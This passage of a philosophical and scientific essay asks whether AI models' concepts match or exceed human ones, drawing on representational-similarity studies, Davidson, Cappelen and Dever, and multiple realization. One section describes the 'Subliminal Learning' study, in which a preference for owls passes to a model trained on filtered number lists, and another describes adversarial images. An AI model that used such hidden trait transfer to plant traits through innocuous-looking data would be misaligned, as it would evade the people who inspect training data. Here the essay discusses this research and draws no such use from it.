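Comparing the person with Model B starts with subtracting each column's average from its scores, which leaves 2, 1 and −3 for the person and −0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 for the model. The products of the paired numbers add up to −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.1. The squares add up to 14 for the person and 0.26 for the model. Dividing 1.1 by √(14 × 0.26) gives a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Model A's correlation with the person is 0.75.

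Another comparison uses only each animal's nearest neighbour. The person and Model A agree on all three animals. For both, the nearest neighbour of the robin and of the mouse is the bat, and the nearest neighbour of the bat is the robin. Model B agrees with the person on two out of three, because it puts the mouse nearest to the bat. Model A's distances still differ from the person's, since it puts a bat and a mouse almost as far apart as a robin and a mouse.

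Such tables capture only part of how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 finding that these judgements depend on context and direction. People tend to judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea, but the angle between two lists of numbers is the same in both directions.

### Why concepts might converge

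*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for convergence, compares models with each other. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences are like shadows cast by the world.

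Huh and colleagues tested whether language models and vision models represent things similarly, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured what fraction of items the two lists shared. The lists overlapped more for better language models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, although with 1,024 pictures chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

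Their explanation starts from what tends to occur together. Some training methods lead a network to make the similarity of two things *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

*log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]*

where *P(a, b)* is the probability that they occur close together, and *P(a)* and *P(b)* are their separate probabilities. If surfboards turn up near beaches ten times as often as chance would predict, the similarity is log 10. In an ideal world where every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures and text would give the same value. Colours come close to this ideal. Models that learn which colours occur together, either in text or in images, arrange them much as human perception does. But touch reveals shape and not colour, and no picture quite conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

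In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins argue that artificial networks and brains are more likely to be alike if they can do the same difficult task. They call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second, so a harder task has fewer possible solutions. For example, many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand classes. Since people recognize objects too, a network that can sort the photographs is more likely to resemble the human visual system. Cao and Yamins compare this similarity to that of fins, which evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals.

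However, having fewer possible solutions does not necessarily make them more alike. For example, two proofs of the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to *n* can both be complete but have little in common. Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution, and they expect solutions to be similar only in what matters for the task.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the idea into theorems. One of them concerns two networks whose activations a simple linear formula can convert into each other at two neighbouring layers. At the earlier layer, the share of one network's units that match individual units in the other is then at least

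*units the task requires / units the network has*

In a layer of 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% match if the task requires 900 of them, but only 10% if it requires 100. The result is strongest for networks with almost no spare capacity. Large language models seem to have plenty, which is one reason Beckmann and Queloz give for the models' mixture of mechanisms. The theorems also apply to simpler kinds of network, so they give little reason to expect a chatbot's concepts to match ours in detail.

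### Agreement on neighbours but not on distances

The evidence that models converge has also become weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises the scores that chance produces on measures that compare all the items at once. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

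To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and repeated the whole search many times. They then counted only the part of each real score that exceeded what the shuffled data normally produced. The table shows how closely agreement followed the language model's ability across 204 pairs of vision and language models.

| What the measure compares | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
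|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which things are close to which, but not on how far apart they are. Model A in the example matches the person in this way. They call their conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

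Two later papers dispute how much was lost. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items into a single network by the shortest possible connections. Better models also agreed more on these links, which suggested that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour. They also argue that the correction can remove a real trend along with the false one. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the overall measure still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider global convergence an open question.

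Even the agreement on neighbours is fairly coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and the best match for a photograph of a car may be any other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while pairs of models of the same type still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

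Longer captions, which leave out less of the picture, increased the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, vision and language models largely agreed on how whole classes relate to each other, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. When Koepke and colleagues compared individual photographs across all classes, the agreement was only 51 to 58% of that between vision models. They say the disagreement lies in the fine detail within classes, but this fits poorly with their finding that agreement within single classes reached 77 to 85% of the level between vision models.

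Language models no longer consistently agree more with vision models as they become more capable. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that the newer ones, which are better at reasoning, agreed with vision models less than the earlier trend predicted.

### Comparing models with people

Studies that compare models with people also find that their concepts match better in broad outline than in detail. Shani and colleagues, whose compression study found that models group words more efficiently than people do, used ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered each model's representations and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers.

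The models did much worse at ranking the members of a category by how typical they are. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so "robin" should be closer than "penguin" to "bird" in a model's representations. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and the human ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep such fine distinctions because the distinctions help with flexible reasoning. That explanation goes beyond their data, and they found no clear link between how efficiently a model compresses and how well it does on a test of general knowledge. They measured distances between words inside the models, and a model could rank birds correctly when asked without storing the ranking as distances.

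Models' concepts appear closer to humans' when the models are asked to choose between objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices in which language models and multimodal models, which also process images, picked the odd one out of three objects. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a similar number of choices that people had already made about the same 1,854 objects. These objects form more than a billion possible trios, so each dataset covers less than 0.5% of them. Researchers therefore look for a small set of dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or a food, that predicts the remaining choices.

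Du and colleagues found 66 dimensions in the models' choices, most of which people could interpret. These dimensions also corresponded to activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. Multimodal models made choices more like people's than text-only models did, according to Xinhua (2025). Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical. The match with brain activity is limited evidence of similar concepts, because any system that separates faces from places will partly match a brain that does so.

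The gaps in models' concepts depend partly on their training data. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by models. Models trained only on text came close to people on properties such as how emotional a word is, but not on those that involve the senses or movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to GPT-4's training on images. GPT-4 also improved on ratings related to touch, a sense neither model has. A gap that shrinks when a model gets more of the kinds of input people get suggests a difference in degree.

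Anthis and colleagues review studies of personality tests in which language models reproduced the broad patterns of human answers but matched them less well on individual questions.

### Image features that people cannot see

All these comparisons use ordinary words and pictures, so they face a problem familiar from older philosophical debates about the mind. Suppose an animal's brain enters some state whenever the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses and sometimes occur by mistake, or it might represent anything that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night. Two systems could therefore agree on every daytime picture and still have different concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between similarity tables cannot settle what such a state represents.

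Adversarial images show a difference of this sort. They are photographs altered so slightly that people notice no change, yet a network that recognized a dog in the original confidently classifies the altered version as a cat. Researchers long treated this as a malfunction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested another explanation on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture until a network put it in a chosen wrong class, then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled.

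A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63% of unaltered pictures correctly when the wrong labels had been chosen at random. In a stricter version, all the pictures in each class were given the label of the next class, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The invisible alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help predict what they show.

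In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out that such patterns could be real properties of cats and dogs that people fail to notice, or artefacts of how networks process images. An artefact depends on the type of network, but it can still be informative. Lens flare, for example, comes from the camera, but it shows roughly where the sun was.

Later work suggests that the patterns are artefacts, but does not settle the matter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. If the patterns were simply properties of cats, we would expect them to help those networks too. However, people can also pick up on the patterns to some extent. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which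 looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, although neither version contained a cat.

The experiments on training used image classifiers, which are much simpler than current chatbots, but the results are better evidence for a difference in kind than the gap in sensory knowledge is. The classifiers get part of their accuracy from patterns that have almost no effect on human judgements, so they do not merely have less of what people use to recognize a cat.

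### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although nothing in the lists had any apparent connection with owls.

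The trait generally did not pass between models that started from different weights, and a model did not acquire it by reading the lists in a prompt, without training on them. This suggests that the numbers do not mean "owl" to models in a code that people cannot read. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two networks start from the same weights, a small step that makes one imitate the other's output on any task also tends to move its weights toward the other's. The imitating network then becomes more like the other in general, including in its preference for owls.

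Subliminal learning is therefore better evidence of how these networks learn than of what they represent. People have nothing like it, since nobody acquires a friend's taste in animals by studying numbers the friend wrote down. Subliminal learning also suggests a limit to how far models have converged, since one would expect the trait to pass more easily between different models if they organized everything in exactly the same way.

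### What training on human text explains

Human and model concepts match best on broad categories. They match less well on how typical each member of a category is, on what things look and feel like, and on the small cues used to decide whether a picture shows a cat.

Human text can explain much of the match. People write about robins and sparrows in similar sentences, so a program that predicts words is likely to represent them similarly. In the study by Shani and colleagues, even simple programs from the early 2010s, which learned only which words occur near each other, came close to the best scores of modern language models. A model that shares our categories may therefore have learned them from human writing, so the match is only weak evidence that any capable mind would form the same ones.

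Vision models make a better test because some of them learn without captions or labels, though people still took the photographs and chose what to photograph. A system that had learned about the world without human data would be better still, but none of these studies includes one. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that people cannot express, so agreement between models would not be enough to show that their concepts match human ones.

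A model may also share a category with people but not use it as they would. The chatbots that recommended walking to the car wash presumably group cars with vans and washing with cleaning, much as people do. Similarity tables show which things are grouped together, but not whether a model will infer that someone must drive because the car has to be at the car wash.

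## Whether a model could have concepts humans cannot express

Similarity tables cover things that people already have words for, so they can't reveal a distinction that a model uses and people lack. Such a distinction would be the clearest difference in conceptual content, but "humans cannot express it" could mean several things. A model might pick out a disease that no doctor has noticed, and people would then lack only a name for it. It might use a category that people could learn only with long practice. On the strongest reading, it would have a concept that no human could grasp, and some philosophers doubt that this idea makes sense.

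### Davidson's argument

The best-known argument for this doubt is older than language models and concerns human languages. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that another culture or period might have a conceptual scheme, or system of concepts, that we could never translate into our own. The main argument has six steps:

1. People share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each other's languages. A wholly different scheme would therefore need a language that we could not translate at all.
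2. To recognize such a language, we would need some sign other than translation that it is a language. The usual suggestion is that a language organizes the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
3. Organizing something means arranging the things in it, as one arranges the shoes and shirts in a closet. A language that organizes the same things as ours must distinguish those things, so we could translate much of it.
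4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. A wholly different scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable".
5. We don't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translation. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the German.
6. We therefore cannot make sense of a wholly different scheme.

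Davidson takes the link between truth and translation from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence in it, a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white."

Davidson argues that a chain of translators would not get around the argument. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but that we cannot translate Plutonian. We would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they seemed to tell us so, we would start to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. The same doubt would arise if one language model's output described another model as having a concept that humans could not express.

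Davidson treats partial failures of translation differently. One language may have a word with no match in another, and we can make sense of this gap because the rest translates well. But even then, we never have to conclude that the speakers have different concepts rather than different beliefs. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar type of sailing boat, the friend may have misidentified the boat or may use the word differently. Similarly, if a network labels an altered photograph of a dog "cat", it may have misclassified the dog, or its label may not mean what we mean by "cat".

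### Objections to Davidson

One objection is that the argument confuses what people could recognize with what can exist. Tarski's requirement applies to theories of truth that people write down. If we could never write one for some language, this might only show that our abilities are limited.

Thomas Nagel raised a similar objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). According to *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Nagel takes Davidson to hold that nothing can exist unless someone with roughly our mental capacities could conceive of it. He responds by comparing us with people whose mental age stays at nine. Many facts are beyond them, and other facts might be beyond us in the same way.

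Edward (2021), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that Nagel has not made a convincing case against this view, and that there is reason to doubt Davidson held it. Davidson's stated conclusion is only that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. He adds that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot say that everyone shares one either.

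Nagel's comparison is also compatible with Davidson's argument against wholly different conceptual schemes, which does not rule out a few untranslatable concepts within a mostly shared language. Adults and nine-year-olds share most of their language, so adults can tell what the children are missing. A language model may be in a similar position. It learned from human writing, so most of its concepts probably have human counterparts, and any that humans could not express would be exceptions.

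*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) gives two more reasons why translation might fail. We might see that a system sorts things intelligently but find that its sorting matches none of our categories. Davidson's method might also not apply, because it works out what speakers mean and what they believe together, and an AI system may have no beliefs or desires.

Davidson could answer that something without beliefs has no language to translate. But a network without beliefs may still draw distinctions internally, and researchers can study these without relying on its words. Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences that a speaker accepts as true, whereas a researcher can also change a network's activations and observe the effect. Davidson did not consider this kind of evidence in his original argument.

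### What could give an AI system's states their content

Cappelen and Dever illustrate alien content with a community where people have started to die younger. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. It finds one crucial factor and points to signs of it in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, or it might be a cause that fits none of our categories, in which case people would not know what sort of thing to look for.

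The source of an AI system's content may be alien too. Philosophers disagree about whether human words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, from social conventions, or from a chain of use that leads back to the thing named. An AI system may lack intentions and be unable to take part in conventions. If so, something else would have to give its words meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest, for example, that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text.

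Allowing new sources of content makes it easy to find content anywhere. Someone could insist that a pet rock says it is snowing because the position of quartz crystals fixes meaning in rocks. Cappelen and Dever answer with a comparison to recessions. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so a society without money could have one if barter declined, but everyone needing a haircut could not be a recession. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, its source must explain why those conditions hold the place they do, and quartz crystals cannot explain this. This reply works less well for very alien content, which may not involve truth at all. For that, Cappelen and Dever look for something in the AI system that plays a role similar to content's, such as letting us assess how well the system does its job.

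Cappelen and Dever note that a system could acquire human concepts in an alien way, or alien concepts in a familiar way. The fact that a model acquires its concepts in an unusual way is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people could not express what it represents.

Other philosophers deny that a model's words have any content to translate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Kim argues in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet* (2024) that GPT-4's outputs currently mean nothing, even on the theory Cappelen and Dever proposed in their earlier book. Both arguments are about the text models produce, so they do not settle whether activations inside a model represent anything.

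### Strange words and strange grammar

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund assumes that AI systems use language and distinguishes three ways it could differ from human language. The mildest involves odd predicates like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Some such predicates might be too odd for people to learn in practice, but they are still predicates, so Eklund reserves the word "alien" for deeper differences. A language might build its sentences from parts that are not names, predicates or any other familiar type of expression. Or it might describe the world without having anything that is true or false.

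How a sentence looks is a poor guide to such differences. "Socrates Plato" doesn't look like an English sentence, but a language could use two names side by side to make the ordinary claim that the first person is the second. Sentences that look familiar could also have an alien structure. Eklund considers whether a chatbot's English might have one because the chatbot learned it through general-purpose learning, without any ability specific to language. Eklund sees many problems with this speculation, since such a system could also learn English with its usual structure. But there would be less reason to expect a language that AI systems developed for themselves to resemble ours.

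Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because the arguments against them fail. That is a modest basis for the view, and it gives no reason to think that any existing model uses an alien language.

We may also be able to express any alien concept easily, by borrowing it. If angels have a word "flurg", we can stipulate that our word "F" refers to whatever they use "flurg" for. Eklund objects that we would still not represent it the way the angels do. *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026) argues that a more sophisticated version of this method can represent anything that any language can. On its account, a language is alien if understanding it directly requires mental resources that people do not use for human languages. The method would let us talk about the subject matter of such a language without understanding it as directly as we understand our own.

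Cappelen and Dever see a similar limit to borrowing. We could define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", but we would learn nothing about the feature from this definition. So a concept is untranslatable in a serious sense only if people could not learn to use it, even if they could easily name it.

### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues set out in September 2026 how researchers might look for such concepts in language models. They call the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses *M*, and the part of this set that people can adequately relate to their own concepts *H*. What remains is

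*X = M \ H*

where the backslash means "without". They call the members of *X* "xeno-representations". Nothing in these definitions guarantees that *X* has any members.

Pierucci and colleagues count the possible properties of a network's states to show that some could be concepts humans cannot express. A *state* is one possible combination of activations at some point in a network. A *property* is any division of the states into those that have it and those that don't. A network with *N* possible states has 2ᴺ properties, because each state can either have a property or lack it. The table shows how fast this number grows if each unit can only be on or off.

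| Units | Possible states | Possible properties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 20 | about 1 million | a number with about 316,000 digits |

With 20 units, listing which states have a given property takes about a million bits, or some 131,000 characters of text. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than that, because there are far fewer such descriptions than properties.

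If the activations could take infinitely many values, some properties would have no finite description. Every finite description can be put in a list, from shortest to longest, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every property. Given any list of properties, we can number some of the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a new property that state 1 has exactly if it lacks the first property on the list, state 2 has exactly if it lacks the second, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list.

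The argument is valid, but it concerns possible properties, and a model may use very few of them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that most of the properties are arbitrary divisions. The same count applies to 20 brain cells that either fire or stay silent, and even to 20 light switches, so the count alone does not show that a system has concepts humans cannot express.

Any distinction that an actual network computes also has a finite description. The network's weights are a finite list of numbers that, together with its design, determine how it responds to every state. Cantor's proof therefore does not apply to the distinctions that matter here. The remaining question is whether a person could understand such a description. Length alone does not answer it, because a human concept need not have a short description. Most people, for example, can recognize a friend's face in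 almost any light but could not write down a rule for doing so.

### Locating a concept without saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues are more persuasive when they separate designating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers designate a pattern of activations by stating where it occurs, what activates it and what happens when they change it. To interpret it, they have to say what distinction it draws. Similarly, biologists who study sperm whales can describe the rhythm and tempo of the whales' calls, but they do not know what many of the calls are for.

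One of the paper's hypothetical examples shows how the two tasks could differ in a model. One feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. A person would say that each case overturns an expectation, but the feature might respond to only a minority of overturned expectations, those that share some more specific structure. "Overturned expectation" would then only roughly describe what the feature detects.

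Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that pass three tests:

1. **Stability.** The pattern recurs across different prompts and sets of data.
2. **Effect.** Strengthening or removing the pattern changes what the model does, in a way that random changes of the same size do not. Researchers should fix the procedure in advance and use data that played no part in finding the pattern.
3. **Resistance to interpretation.** Attempts to say what the pattern means give weak or conflicting answers, while the pattern itself remains stable.

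For the test of effect, they suggest calculating a ratio called a Bayes factor:

*P(results | the pattern has its own effect) / P(results | any disturbance would do the same)*

A ratio of 20 would mean that the results were 20 times more probable if the pattern had an effect of its own than if it had none. This test matters because a pattern can vary with a property of the input without contributing much to the output. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features matched understandable properties but had little influence on the computation.

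A pattern that researchers cannot interpret is weaker evidence, because they may have missed the right description. Networks that multiply seemed to use a jumble of frequencies until an analysis listed the numbers in a different order. A pattern could also combine several ordinary concepts, since networks can store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap. The pattern would then seem to mean different things in different cases, even though each concept was easy to express.

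The boundary is unclear even in the paper's own examples. One example, the "echoid", makes words that are far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say people could describe this regularity completely, which would put it in *H* by their own definition. They never say how good a description has to be to count as adequate.

A direct test would be to teach people the distinction. Researchers could show volunteers many labeled examples of inputs that activate the pattern and inputs that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. If the volunteers succeeded, they would have lacked only a word or some practice. If they kept failing while the pattern remained stable and continued to affect the model, the case that the concept was beyond them would be stronger, though other people with better training might still learn it.

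### Whether researchers have found one

Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case of an untranslatable concept, and all their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. Cappelen and Dever argue only that AI systems could have alien content, and Eklund argues only that alien languages are possible.

The lack of cases may be partly due to how researchers search. To find how a model represents truth or sentiment, they usually start with examples that people have labelled. Some methods start without labels, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can name what they find. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. They suggest that familiar concepts turn up so often because the methods used are better at finding them.

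This is a good reason not to treat the lack of cases as strong evidence that models have only human concepts, but a biased search is not evidence that they have other concepts either. The bias is also only partial, since researchers have found mechanisms that no person uses, such as the one in the network that adds with five circles. School trigonometry was enough to explain that mechanism. However, the tracing method that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku explains only a minority of prompts. Much of the rest could be ordinary concepts that nobody has yet disentangled, and some of it could be untranslatable.

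The closest thing to an example of a concept humans cannot express may be the patterns, barely noticeable to people, that help image classifiers tell cats from dogs. But people can often understand a distinction they cannot see. We cannot see the ultraviolet markings that bees see on flowers, for example, but we know what the bees are responding to.

Smell is a similar case. Pierucci and colleagues describe a neural network that maps molecules by how they smell. The map also predicts how the senses and brains of distantly related animals respond to the same molecules. Everyday language has few words for the distinctions the map captures, but researchers can still look for what molecules close together on the map have in common.

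Untranslatable concepts may be more likely where human language has less influence on training. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues in which AI agents learned to cooperate by exchanging signals of their own. The agents did their task almost perfectly, but people found the signals hard to interpret. Signals that are hard to interpret can still stand for ordinary things, so researchers would have to work out what these ones stand for before calling the agents' concepts alien.

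## When a difference in mechanism makes a different cognitive kind

Most people add 36 and 59 by adding the columns and carrying, while Claude 3.5 Haiku combines estimates of the total with an exact last digit. The model could have the same ability as people, produced in another way, or it could have a different ability. Philosophers treat this as a question about *cognitive kinds*, which are categories of mental capacity whose members have enough in common that findings about some help to explain and predict the rest. Episodic memory, the memory of personal experiences, is a common example. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when a difference in mechanism makes a different kind, and addition is a useful case to try them on because researchers know something about both methods.

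### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and store in a machine those in which one side's replies are always sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

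The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the moves are brilliant but aren't evidence of the player's own skill.

Block estimates that the list would hold roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is against a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. But Block designed the machine to reply as sensibly as an intelligent person in any conversation of up to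 an hour, so the objection works only if behaviour means more than giving sensible replies.

The argument allows that a mind could work differently from ours and still be intelligent. Block also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that their minds work very differently from ours, as if an engineer had made other choices at every stage. Block thinks denying that the Martians are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". The look-up machine is not intelligent because its processing lacks a certain richness, not because it differs from ours. Block suspects that this richness involves abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he has no full account of it.

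Some critics think language models are look-up tables too. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that they are not only that, and cites an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which they gave a model 60 colour names with their numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the names so that the pairs of names and codes were new but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. A stored list of colours could not explain the model's success with the new pairs.

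A critic might reply that the models use an approximate table, but Yetman argues that a program with such a table does more than retrieve stored answers. A translation program that has stored "kitten" could handle the new word "kitty" by comparing the words' features, in this case the pairs of letters they share. The difference between looking up an answer and working it out therefore depends partly on how general the stored features are. Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for "6 plus 9" resembles an entry in a table, but it applies to many sums, so Block's argument does not rule out that the model is genuinely adding.

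### Multiple realization and levels of description

The Martians fit *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Its main rival in the 1960s was the identity theory, according to which every type of mental state is a type of brain state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, the identity theory is false if even one mental state has a different physical basis in different creatures. For example, if an octopus and a person can both feel pain but their nervous systems have no relevant state in common, then pain is not a type of brain state. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that such cases, which philosophers call *multiple realization*, almost certainly exist.

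McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, give the example of a chess pawn, which can be a piece of wood, a coconut on a beach or an icon on a screen. Its starting position and legal moves make it a pawn, so some physical differences don't change what kind of thing something is. Separating the levels at which two systems can differ helps identify the differences that do.

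The vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels, using a cash register as the example:

1. **The task** is what the system computes and why. A cash register adds because prices should follow certain rules. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These rules define addition.
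2. **The algorithm** is how the system does the task, including how it represents the numbers. A cash register may use ordinary digits, start from the right and carry.
3. **The hardware** is the physical device that carries out the algorithm.

Marr points out that a child who adds by carrying digits may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, although a brain and electronic circuits have little else in common. The table also includes the language model.

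| | Task | Algorithm | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Addition | Add the columns and carry | Brain |
| Cash register | Addition | Add the columns and carry | Electronic circuits |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Addition | Estimate the size and find the last digit | Computer chips |

The child, the cash register and the language model all perform the same task, addition. The two machines differ from the child in hardware, but the child and the cash register use the same algorithm, while the language model uses a different one. Yet few people would say that a cash register understands addition as a child does, since it cannot tell when a problem calls for adding. Sharing an algorithm is therefore not enough for two systems to understand something in the same way.

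The algorithm still matters because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when a task pushes them to their limits or deprives them of information they need, which are Marr's conditions for exposing an algorithm. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but cannot make this mistake with 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry. If the description of the model's pathways is right, a bad estimate of size could cause errors in both sums, with the model answering 85 or 105 to the first and 63 or 83 to the second.

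The two methods may not do the same task when the numbers are long. Column addition works for numbers of any length. A method that uses only an estimate and the last digit must get the estimate within about four of the right answer, however large the answer is. For a ten-digit total, this means an accuracy of about one part in a billion. The model would need more pathways for the digits in between, or would have to work through the number in pieces. Otherwise, it would match the child only on short sums.

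### Which differences count

Two corkscrews of the same design but with handles of different colours both pull corks. They differ physically, but nobody would say that they are two ways of being a corkscrew. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro try to exclude such easy cases. On their account, things of types A and B are multiple realizations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

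1. One system of classification puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another system of classification puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second system are among those that put them together in the first.
4. The difference between them goes beyond the ordinary variation within the kind.

The colour of a handle fails condition 3 because it plays no part in pulling corks. A slightly longer handle affects the pull but fails condition 4, because handle length varies even among corkscrews of one design. Shapiro suggests that simple and compound eyes may be a real case of multiple realization.

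Addition meets the first three conditions. The child and the model would both pass a school test of addition, but classifying them by algorithm would separate them. The child gets correct totals by carrying and the model gets them through parallel pathways, so the difference is not incidental to their ability to add.

Condition 4 is harder to judge, because people already add in several ways. Whether the model realizes the same ability differently depends on whether its method differs from people's methods more than those differ from one another.

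Neither result would mean that the model has a different kind of ability. But these conditions could never show that it had one, because they assume a classification that already groups the two together. Someone who denies that the model really adds would reject that classification.

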